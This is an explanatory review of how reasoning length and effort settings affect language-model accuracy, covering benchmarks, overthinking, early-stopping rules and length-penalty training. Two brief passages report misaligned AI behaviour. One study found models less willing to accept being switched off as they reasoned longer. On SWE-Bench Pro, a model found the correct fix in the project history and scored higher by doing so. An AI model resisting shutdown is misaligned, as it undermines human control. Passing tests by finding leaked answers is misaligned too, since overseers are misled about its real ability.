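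Accuracy rose steadily as the team allowed more tokens, and adding "Wait" repeatedly raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Accuracy leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The steep early part of this curve shows that cutting a model off before it finishes reasoning lowers its accuracy. Only the "Wait" part tests whether a model should think for longer than it chooses to, and there the model solved two more problems.

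### What the effort setting buys in 2026

Users now usually choose an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, instead of a number of tokens. Launch announcements contain little information about how accuracy differs between settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the best score at any effort setting, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores at the highest available setting unless it notes otherwise. Most curves of accuracy against effort come from outside tests.

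*Argo-Bench* (2026) has 210 tasks in which a model works as a data analyst for a simulated food-delivery company whose database has 235 tables. The scores in the table below are means out of 100.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
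| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models improve substantially with each increase in effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only Google model in the test, stops improving at medium effort. Its small drop at high effort is well within the margin of error, since each model attempted each task only once per setting.

Extra effort helped on a task that required a model to work out which customers were members when they received a promotion. Only Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol got the whole table right. All three did so at extra-high effort and failed at every lower setting. GPT-6.1 Sol first based its rule on the contract dates, then checked it against one day's orders and found 1,057 that should have carried a member's benefit but didn't. It rebuilt the rule and found 903 errors in the other direction. After reading about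 the contract's seven-day grace period, it rebuilt the rule again, which left seven mismatches. The extra work helped because the model could check its rule against the database.

Without such a check, revision can be useless. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) asks models to predict how measurements will rank a set of items. On 100 tasks, Astra at maximum effort ran for a median of 4.8 times as long as at medium effort and scored no better. It usually wrote a complete ranking about a quarter of the way through, and that draft was as good as the final version. Its later swaps of two items were no more likely to be right than random swaps.

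ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, found that the value of reasoning effort also depends on whether the reasoning is preserved between requests. In ARC-AGI-3, models play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a set-up that carried forward only the notes Astra chose to write with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning.

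| Effort | Notes only | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, Astra's score rose by 45 points from low to maximum effort, although low effort did worse than none. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored near the ceiling at every setting, so more effort could add little. Higher effort also made the whole run cheaper. With preserved reasoning, the cost fell from $23,457 at no effort to $17,332 at maximum, presumably because better planning saved moves. More thinking per step therefore doesn't necessarily increase total compute in a task with many steps.

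Effort labels are also a poor guide when comparing models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), reasoning tokens never fell as the setting rose, but they peaked at 1,076 per trial for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,611 for GPT-5.2. Developers build the settings differently. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning, while Kimi K3 was trained with a penalty for exceeding one.

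### Why more effort sometimes buys nothing

A model that is nearly always right has little to gain from thinking longer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right dictionary meaning for a word. GPT-5.5 rose from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at extra-high, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% at low effort to 84.3% at its best. But weaker models don't always gain more. On Argo-Bench, the strong Opus 5.5 gained 27 points and the small GPT-6 Luna only 9.

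Reasoning also can't supply evidence that a model failed to take in. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on images that people find easy to inspect. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort increased its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% (from two to nine of 85 questions), at nearly 100 times the cost per question. For Anthropic's Fable 5, spending 31 times as much did not improve accuracy. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests whether models can physically explain what images show, higher effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The paper suggests that longer reasoning may bring in more details of the image, but the model may still misread them.

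Sometimes the test itself limits how much a model gains from thinking longer. *CLASHarness* (2026) measured ten models on computer tasks in which several agents can get in each other's way. From low to high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 3.7 each, while five models showed no significant change. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 10.5 points, failing 63 tasks it had passed at low effort and passing no new ones. At higher effort, models took more actions, and some reached the test's step limit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.3% at low effort, 23.8% at medium and 22.8% at high, while the share of its runs that reached the limit rose from 0.8% to 6.2%. A higher limit might eliminate this kind of drop.

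Chance explains other apparent losses. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at both settings, one run at each will show a loss 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance predicts. The losses matter to a user who gets only one run, but they are not evidence that thinking harder made the model less likely to solve those tasks.

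Accuracy gains from longer thinking can also be misleading. SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, originally included each project's history, which could contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the rise in scores with effort may therefore come from a more persistent search for an existing answer.

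### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy is still the July 2025 study by Gema and colleagues. They tested nine models: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, two from Qwen, and DeepSeek R1. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks did not fall as reasoning got longer, so the team designed tasks that might expose a decline.

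**Counting with distractors.** The model reads about two items, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statistics or program code, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without reasoning. With larger reasoning budgets, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractors were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. Its reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant material, sometimes after it had considered the simple answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady with mathematical distractors and improved with code.

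Some test questions resemble a famous problem, such as the birthday paradox, but ask something trivial, such as how many rooms the text mentions. Opus 4 and R1 got worse at these questions with larger reasoning budgets. The models tended to do better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise, which suggests that they were applying memorised solutions to problems they recognised.

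The models estimated students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Showing it eight or sixteen examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this.

In logic grid puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to match people to properties. When Gema and colleagues ranked responses to the same puzzle by length, the longer ones were less accurate for all three models they describe in detail. When they set the reasoning budget instead, only R1's accuracy clearly declined. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, and o3's changes were mostly within the noise.

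The study also asked models how they felt about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

The counting results are the most convincing because researchers set the reasoning budget and the questions were too easy for difficulty to explain the decline. They show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but the tasks were built to produce a decline, so they don't measure how common it is. The 2026 effort studies used other tasks and don't test whether these distractors still mislead current models.

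### A rise followed by a fall

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) review several studies in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* and describe the usual curve as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with length, peaks and then declines. They also report that wrong answers are often longer than right ones, but this is a comparison between responses and has the weaknesses described above.

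A simple calculation shows how the same habit of checking can help on one task and hurt on another. Suppose each extra round of checking corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. If accuracy is $a$ before the round, it is

$$a'=a\,(1-b)+(1-a)\,f$$

afterwards, and repeated rounds bring it to $f/(f+b)$. With $f$ = 10% and $b$ = 2%, that is 83%. A model that starts at 50% on a hard exam climbs towards 83%, while one that starts at 99% on a counting question falls towards it. This fits the near-perfect start of Opus 4 in the counting test. With constant probabilities the curve only rises or only falls, so an inverted U requires checking to become less reliable as the response grows, for instance because the model loses track of a long text or starts to repeat itself.

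Training can change the response length at which accuracy peaks. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model's accuracy collapse, and that ordinary RL gave erratic results with no clear benefit from length. When training rewarded the reasoning process itself, accuracy rose with length to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, at 35–40 tokens. A decline in accuracy with length may therefore come from a model's training rather than from a general limit of reasoning.

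### Abandoning a good line too early

A long response can also suffer from what researchers call underthinking. Hu and colleagues describe models that generate many candidate solutions but don't explore the promising ones enough. They also cite evidence that models spend too much time on simple problems and too little on complex ones, and that reasoning on very complex problems can get shorter even when plenty of tokens remain.

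A small change in how often a model switches approaches can greatly affect how often it finishes a solution. If a solution takes ten paragraphs and the model has a 10% chance of switching to another approach after each one, it will get through all ten without switching only 35% of the time. With a 3% chance, it will do so 74% of the time. The model that switches more often may well write the longer response, because it keeps starting again.

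Underthinking could therefore explain some of the errors in long responses. On the logic grid puzzles, Gema and colleagues found that the shortest responses worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often tested one hypothesis after another and second-guessed correct deductions. A larger budget alone won't fix this, and inserting "Wait" could make it worse by prompting another change of direction. However, the evidence is weaker than for overthinking, because a reader who judges an abandoned line of reasoning to be promising usually already knows the answer.

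### One long chain or several short ones?

A user with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long chain of thought or for several shorter, independent attempts. The accuracy of several attempts depends on how the user picks an answer from them. The table gives the accuracy of five attempts when a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, and when a majority vote decides between two possible answers.

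| One short attempt | Five attempts with a checker | Five attempts with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 94% |

A single chain with five times the tokens is the better use of compute only if it beats these figures. If a short attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the long chain 70%, five short attempts are more accurate than the long chain when a checker can pick out a correct answer, but less accurate when the answer is chosen by vote. Voting does better than the table's figures when wrong answers differ from one another, since a correct answer can then win with less than half of the votes. Both columns also assume that the chance of success is the same for every question. Extra attempts would not help a model that always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest.

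One long chain of reasoning has an advantage over several short ones when each step depends on the one before. Gema and colleagues estimate that filling in an eight-by-eight logic grid takes about 6,400 tokens, even without mistakes. Four attempts of 1,600 tokens each would use the same number of tokens in total, but none would be long enough to fill the grid.

Experiments that compare methods at strictly equal token counts are hard to find. Muennighoff and colleagues plot their lengthened chains beside majority voting, but the votes come from the Qwen model before fine-tuning, so the plot compares two different models. *WybeCoder* (2026), which has models write formally verified programs, comes closer. It fixes the total number of calls to the model and looks for the best way to divide them between more attempts and more turns per attempt. Results were best with 6 to 16 turns per attempt,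 after which starting again worked better than continuing. The model usually has more text to process in later turns, so the best length might be shorter if the number of *tokens* were fixed instead.

Majority voting also has diminishing returns. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini got most of their improvement from five samples, and going to 20 added little despite using four times the compute. Claude Opus 4.5 became less accurate overall because voting gave wrong answers to 23% of the easy problems it had solved. One possible explanation, based on the table, is that a vote between two answers lowers accuracy on any question the model gets right less than half the time, including those it happened to solve on a single try.

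A reliable checker also lets a user decide after the first attempt whether to try again with more effort. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the first answer failed the check. This matched or beat always using the highest effort for all eight models on all four benchmarks. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.6% instead of 83.0% at 17.4% lower cost, although four of the other models cost more than they did when always run at the highest effort. Some of the improvement comes from having two chances, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the benefit of varying the effort. When the models chose their own effort from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

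## How much reasoning is wasted, and could the model stop sooner?

A model that can't judge from a task description how much effort to spend might still notice while working that it already has the answer, but early reasoning models often didn't. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) popularised the term "overthinking" for this failure in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. It reached 5 within 39 tokens, then solved the problem another twelve times, using 901 tokens in all. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

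To measure this over a whole test, they defined outcome efficiency as

$$\frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_N}{N},\qquad e_i=\frac{\text{tokens up to the first correct answer}}{\text{tokens in the whole response}},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $e_i$ is the score for question $i$. A response without a correct answer scores 0. For 2 + 3, the ratio is 39/901, or 4.3%. A second measure, process efficiency, is the share of tokens in solutions that try a new approach. The thirteen solutions used seven approaches, which gives 35.8%.

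On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 4.3 solutions and 2,704 tokens per problem, with an outcome efficiency of 51.0%. That figure counts failed problems as zero, so it reflects errors as well as wasted tokens. R1 solved 96.4% of the problems, and dividing 51.0% by 96.4% gives an efficiency of about 53% on those it solved. On average, then, roughly 47% of the response to a solved problem came after the first correct answer. On primary-school word problems, R1 scored 97.1% using 845 tokens per problem, while Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, scored 95.6% using 166.

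### Forcing an answer partway through

Chen and colleagues could only count answers that the model wrote out, but a model may be able to answer long before it writes an answer down. Newer studies therefore cut off a finished chain of thought at regular intervals and append words such as "The final answer is" to make the model answer immediately. The reasoning up to each cut stays the same, so the method avoids the problems of comparing long responses with short ones.

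In a hypothetical example, a model produces an 8,000-token reasoning trace for a question whose answer is 12. A researcher cuts the trace every 1,000 tokens and makes the model answer 16 times at each cut.

| Tokens kept | Most common answer | Right answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 4,000 | 12 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 15 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 16 |
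| 7,000 | 12 | 16 |
| 8,000 | 12 | 15 |

The model first gives its eventual answer 2,000 tokens into the 8,000-token trace, so counting everything after that point as waste gives 75%. Counting from 4,000 tokens, where it settles on that answer, gives 50%, and counting from 6,000 tokens, where its accuracy first peaks, gives 25%. All three definitions are reasonable, so a waste percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

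*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, May 2026) used the first definition and tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions. Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer, whether or not that answer was right.

In October, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) used the third in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They collected 92,448 traces, averaging 8,281 tokens, from six open models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and forced 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of a trace came after its accuracy had first peaked. The share ranged from 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

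### Why the two figures can't be compared

Several differences in method explain why one estimate of waste is about half and the other nearly two thirds, so the gap doesn't show that waste rose. Both teams tested the same three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model. Guan and colleagues report 65% to 74% for these four, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap.

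Guan and colleagues score answers against the answer key. If a trace never produces a right answer, its accuracy is zero throughout, so the peak is placed at the very start and the whole trace counts as waste. Min and colleagues would count only the tokens after the model first reached its wrong answer. The best accuracy along a trace averages about 81%, so at most 19% of traces can be without a right answer. Even if all 19% were, the remaining traces would still average about 56% waste.

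The forced answers also differ in length. Min and colleagues allowed about 30 tokens for a mathematics answer, enough to state a number, while Guan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096, enough to work the problem out. Guan and colleagues' models got 69% of MATH500 right on average with no prior reasoning, so some of the waste they measured is working that the model could move into its answer, where they didn't count it.

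The October figure of 64.3% also depends on the number of forced answers per cut. With four instead of 16, it would have been 74.7%. A trace that has reached an 80% chance of a right answer will get four out of four 41% of the time, and so appear to have peaked already, but 16 out of 16 only 3% of the time. More answers per cut would probably lower the figure further.

In the invented trace, the May definition gives the highest waste because it ignores the model's return to a wrong answer at 3,000 tokens, so not every difference raises the October figure. The May figure is still closer to what a user might hope to save, since its short forced answers leave the model little room to reason further within them.

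### Right answers that the model abandons

A model that keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer may still end with it and only waste tokens, or it may end with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, June 2026) calls the first case verbose overthinking and the second harmful overthinking.

In one example, a model had to say which species would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first gave the right answer, krill, then switched to herring, although it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase. In a set of 4,842 harmful traces from models that work with images, a judge model most often attributed the error to faulty logic or a misreading of the image. Arithmetic was never the most common cause.

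Averaged over those image models, harmful overthinking occurred on about 10% of questions. The rates were higher for two text models, Qwen3 and InternS1. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, Qwen3 had the right answer at some point on 77.9% of questions but ended with it on 55.8%, so its harm rate was 22.1%. On AIME 2025, both models had a harm rate of 33.3%.

These rates include cases in which the model never knew the answer. A model that guesses among four options at each of five cuts will pick the right one at least once 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harm was more common on free-form questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. Of the questions a model got right at some point, it lost the answer on 24% of the free-form questions and 11% of the multiple-choice ones. This is good evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation, although the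 free-form questions may also have been harder.

Sampling several answers at each cut should help, and Guan and colleagues found that accuracy at the end of a trace was on average 9.0 points below its peak. The drop was 1.8 points on MATH500 and 17.0 on GPQA-Diamond. But the highest of many noisy scores overestimates the true peak on average. If a model guessed at random throughout a typical GPQA trace, with about 23 cuts and 16 answers at each, its best score would be about 47% by chance, so it would appear to lose 22 points even though its true accuracy stayed at 25%. Harmful overthinking does happen, as the fruit-counting tests with set reasoning budgets also suggest, but these studies probably overstate how often.

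### Easy, hard and unanswerable questions

Models could cut the largest share of their responses on easy questions. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that do no separate thinking scored 81% to 97% on a set of easy questions and 4% to 32% on a hard set. Chen and colleagues found that QwQ wrote an average of 3.7 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.0 on the two hardest, although its total length rose with difficulty. This could happen if the model learns reasoning habits on hard questions and also applies them to questions it already solves.

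In October's measurements, an average of 79% of each trace was wasted on MATH500 and 57% on the much harder AIME. But AIME traces are longer, so they waste more tokens, about 7,500 per problem compared with 2,900 on MATH500. These counts are approximate because they multiply the average share by the average trace length, while the study averages percentages trace by trace. A developer who wants to cut the total bill therefore needs to consider hard problems as well as easy ones.

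Much of the waste on easy questions also seems avoidable. GPT-OSS-20B scored 93.6% on MATH500 using 1,400 thinking tokens per problem, with 45% waste. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 96.0% using 4,716 tokens per problem, with 92% waste. The extra 2.4 points may matter to some users, but Qwen3 used more than three times as many tokens to get them.

On hard questions, some of the unproductive text comes before the model settles on an answer. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that QwQ and R1 switched approaches more often in wrong responses than in right ones. If a model drops a promising approach, spends 3,000 tokens on other approaches and then settles on a wrong answer, those tokens count as useful under the May definition, and cutting the end of the trace wouldn't save them.

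Questions with missing information cause a different problem. If a model is asked how far a train travels in three hours but isn't given the speed, it should quickly reply that the distance can't be determined. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models identified the missing premise early but then repeatedly questioned their own reasoning and speculated at length about what the user meant. They also cite evidence that RL makes models less likely to decline a question. That could contribute, since rewarding a model only for matching a known answer doesn't teach it when to give up. To measure waste on such questions with forced answers, researchers would have to mark "cannot be determined" as the right answer. The benchmarks in the May and October studies are built around questions that have a definite answer.

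### What the answer key hides

All of these measurements use hindsight. A researcher with the finished trace can see that the last 3,000 tokens didn't change the answer, but the model has to stop or continue before those tokens exist.

Suppose a model's first answer is right on 95% of questions, and a 1,000-token check on every question corrects the other 5%. Then 95% of the checks are wasted, in the sense that the answer was already right, but removing them all would lower accuracy by five points. The model uses 20,000 tokens of checking for each answer it corrects, which is worthwhile for calculating a medical dose but not for answering a trivia question.

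The results from Chen and colleagues allow a similar calculation. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases. Later solutions may have supplied the right answer in the remaining cases, up to 8%, though Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that later solutions add little. If R1 had stopped after its first solution, its MATH500 score could have dropped from 96.4% to about 89%. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an ordinary model, scored 86.8% with 593 tokens per problem. Much of R1's advantage could therefore depend on text that was redundant for most questions. The real loss may be smaller, because stopping would also have prevented some right answers from turning into wrong ones.

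A rule for stopping early needs a signal that doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer. Two obvious signals are the model's confidence when it is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, and whether it gives the same answer at successive cutoff points. Min and colleagues tested a rule based on each signal on recorded traces, checking the answer at the first point where the rule would have stopped.

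| Signal | Wrong when it first triggers | Share of those errors that full reasoning corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 95% | 44% | 42% |
| Same answer three times in a row | 64% | 55% |

Multiplying across the rows shows that about 19% of confidence-based stops and 35% of repetition-based stops would have turned an eventual right answer into a wrong one. A model can repeat a wrong guess for several steps because it hasn't yet reached the reasoning that would change that guess. On two hard benchmarks, stricter thresholds either still stopped the model on many wrong answers or saved few tokens.

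Caldarella and colleagues also tried stopping when an answer repeated. Stopping after five unchanged steps shortened the reasoning from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. They report that the harm rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some rise is possible, because the rule may stop a trace that has gone from right to wrong before it returns to the right answer. But accuracy plus harm rate should equal the share of questions that the model got right at some point, and cutting traces short can't increase that share. On those definitions, the harm rate could have risen to at most 12.3%, so the reported size of the increase is doubtful.

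### How much can a stopping rule save?

Min and colleagues built a more cautious rule, called PUMA. A small separate model compares each reasoning step with the one before and flags steps that add nothing new. PUMA forces an answer only at flagged steps. It stops the reasoning if the answers at two flagged steps in a row match, with confidence above 98% for the first and no marked drop for the second. For four of the five models, a fallback rule can also end a long trace that keeps repeating itself, even if the answer hasn't passed these tests.

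They compared it with other methods that need no retraining. The table averages their results over five models and five benchmarks. The token counts include the forced answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 67.6% | – |
| PUMA | 68.3% | 26% |
| DEER (stops when confident) | 67.0% | 7% |
| Dynasor (stops when answers agree and seem certain) | 62.2% | 8% |
| Prompt asking for concise reasoning | 53.6% | 50% |
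| Prompt asking for no reasoning | 49.0% | 32% |
| Answer Convergence (stops when successive answers agree) | 29.1% | 85% |

PUMA saved about half as much as the May measurement of waste might suggest, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its small accuracy gain over full reasoning depends on how the benchmarks are averaged. The average gives the 30 questions of each AIME exam the same weight as the 675 of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems on which four of the five models did worse with PUMA. If every question is weighted equally, as the study does for token savings, the gain becomes a loss of about 0.4 points.

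The prompt for concise reasoning cut tokens by 50%, close to the measured waste, but lowered accuracy by 14 points, so it evidently removed a lot of useful reasoning too. DEER and Dynasor kept more accuracy but forced answers so often that they sometimes used more tokens than full reasoning. Using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a faster response. In timing tests on three models, DEER was slower than full reasoning on all three, while PUMA was 1.15 to 1.40 times as fast as full reasoning.

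Min and colleagues also removed PUMA's safeguards to see what each one contributed. For the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which scores 58.0% with full reasoning, the results show what further savings cost:

| Version of PUMA | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36% | 60.2% |
| Without the check for repeated steps | 46% | 56.1% |
| Without the confidence test | 55% | 53.7% |
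| Without either test of the answer | 66% | 44.0% |

Cutting about a third of this model's tokens barely lowered its score. Cutting almost half lowered it by two points, and cutting two thirds lowered it by 14. Better rules might change these numbers, but some of the measured waste is clearly harder to remove without lowering the score.

Some of the savings also come from cutting off attempts that would have failed anyway. When the fallback rule ended a trace, the model would have failed with full reasoning in 53% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Stopping these attempts is a sensible way to save money, but it differs from detecting that the reasoning is complete. On programming problems, where a forced answer can't include a whole program, PUMA still saved 18% to 19% of tokens and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

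Guan and colleagues calculated how much thinking perfect decisions could save. To match the accuracy of full reasoning, an ideal rule that decides before each question whether to think needs 71.4% of the full thinking budget. One that sets a token limit for each question needs 35.0%, and one that picks the best stopping point in every trace needs 14.2%. The last figure is lower than the 35.7% left after removing the 64.3% waste because the ideal rule can use no tokens on hopeless traces and doesn't have to reach the peak of every other trace.

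The ideal rules choose using the answer key, and they benefit from the same long forced answers and lucky peaks that inflate the waste figure, so practical rules can't be expected to reach 14.2%. The team adapted one published method of each kind to its test, and all three fell short of the corresponding ideal. The gap reflects both the room for better stopping rules and the advantage of knowing the answer in advance, and the study doesn't separate the two.

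The May and October studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and anyone can interrupt these models' reasoning. One of them is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but OpenAI hides the reasoning of the models it offers only as a service, such as GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't force an answer partway through or apply a rule like PUMA. Users can choose a lower effort setting, but only the developer can make the model stop at the right point in a particular trace.

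## Can training shorten responses without losing accuracy?

Developers can train a model to give shorter responses by lowering the reward for long ones. On easy questions this usually works, and several methods more than halve response length with no measurable loss of accuracy. On hard questions, most of these methods lower accuracy by a few points unless they leave responses nearly as long as before. Many published reductions in length also look larger than they are, because they are measured against the starting model rather than a model that had the same training without the length control.

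### Cutting responses off

The simplest control is a hard cap, which cuts off any response that reaches the limit. A response without a final answer gets no reward. ThinkPrune (2025) lowers the cap in stages, in one version from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. ScaleRL uses a gentler method, a forced ending, which closes the reasoning and lets the model answer with what it has. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also describes a soft cap, which adds a penalty that grows gradually once a response passes a lower threshold.

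A tight length cap can leave the model with little to learn from. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Early in training, all 16 rollouts earned zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because they ran into the cap. Under plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as responses got shorter. The team then discarded groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward, raised the upper clipping limit, and divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. These changes shortened responses by over 70% and, by the team's measurements, accuracy recovered fully. They concluded that the training algorithm matters more than the design of the penalty. More elaborate penalties, used with the same recipe, only moved the model along the same trade-off between length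 and accuracy.

A retest by Wu and colleagues only partly supports the full recovery in accuracy. They compared the released 7-billion-parameter model with its starting model on the same tests, using 32 answers per question. On MATH500, the released model scored 92.4% with 64% fewer tokens, while the starting model scored 92.2%. On AIME 2024, it used 75% fewer tokens but scored 50.6%, compared with 55.1% for the starting model. On AIME 2025, it scored 6.3 points lower.

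The effect on accuracy depended on the length cap in their own 32-billion-parameter models, which were trained with the recipe that also truncates unusually long responses to questions the model always solves. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, accuracy on MATH500 stayed at about 94%, but on AIME 2024 it fell from 72.4% to 65.3%. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the AIME score was 73.2%, and responses were still 60% shorter than at the start. This fits the ScaleRL test in which a higher length limit raised the performance ceiling.

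### The same penalty for every question

A penalty charges for length below the cap as well. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scaled its penalty by the shortest and longest rollouts for the same question. The penalty depends on

$$\frac{|o_i|-\ell_{\text{shortest}}}{\ell_{\text{longest}}-\ell_{\text{shortest}}},$$

which is 0 for the shortest rollout in the group and 1 for the longest. The model therefore doesn't lose reward merely because a question needs long working. But the scale stretches to fit whatever the group contains. If the shortest rollout has 1,000 tokens, the longest pays the full penalty whether it has 9,000 tokens or 1,010.

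Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give the formula for another uniform penalty, under which a right answer earns

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

and a wrong one earns nothing. Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average right answer to that question, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes $z$ into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, a right answer one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.85, and one that is one standard deviation shorter earns 0.95.

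Neither formula accounts for difficulty. The penalty favours the shortest successful attempt as strongly on a question the model solves once in ten attempts as on one it always solves. On a hard question, the shortest success may well be a lucky shortcut, so the penalty can teach the model to skip working that it usually needs.

### A token target in the prompt

L1, from 2025, lets the user set the response length. The prompt includes a target number of tokens, and training rewards the model for answering correctly and for keeping to that number. The user can ask for 1,000 tokens on one question and 4,000 on another.

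*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested released versions of L1 and ThinkPrune alongside the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. AMC is an easier competition than AIME.

| Model | AMC accuracy | AMC tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 63.3% | 11,103 | 31.4% | 16,722 |
| ThinkPrune (hard cap) | 65.9% | 3,451 | 25.9% | 5,999 |
| L1 (token target) | 68.2% | 2,413 | 28.3% | 3,140 |

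L1 and ThinkPrune both improved accuracy on AMC, the easier exam, and lowered it on the harder one. L1 used fewer tokens than ThinkPrune and scored higher on both exams. But the models came from different developers and had different amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length control. Extra RL could account for the gains on AMC.

A token target also requires the user to know how hard the question is, because a target that is too high wastes tokens and one that is too low reduces accuracy. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, varied L1's token budget and found that as it grew, accuracy soon stopped rising on easy tests but kept improving on AIME.

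### Charging more on easy questions

During training, the developer can estimate difficulty from the rollouts themselves, since a question that most of them solve is easy for the current model. Microsoft AI used this for MAI-Thinking-1. Its penalty is

$$w\cdot\rho_q\cdot\frac{|o_i|}{\ell_{\max}},$$

where $w$ is a weight of 0.25, $\rho_q$ is the pass rate on the question and $\ell_{\max}$ is the maximum response length. Take a response that uses half of the maximum. If the model solves the question 80% of the time, the penalty is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10. If it solves the question 10% of the time, the same response costs only 0.0125.

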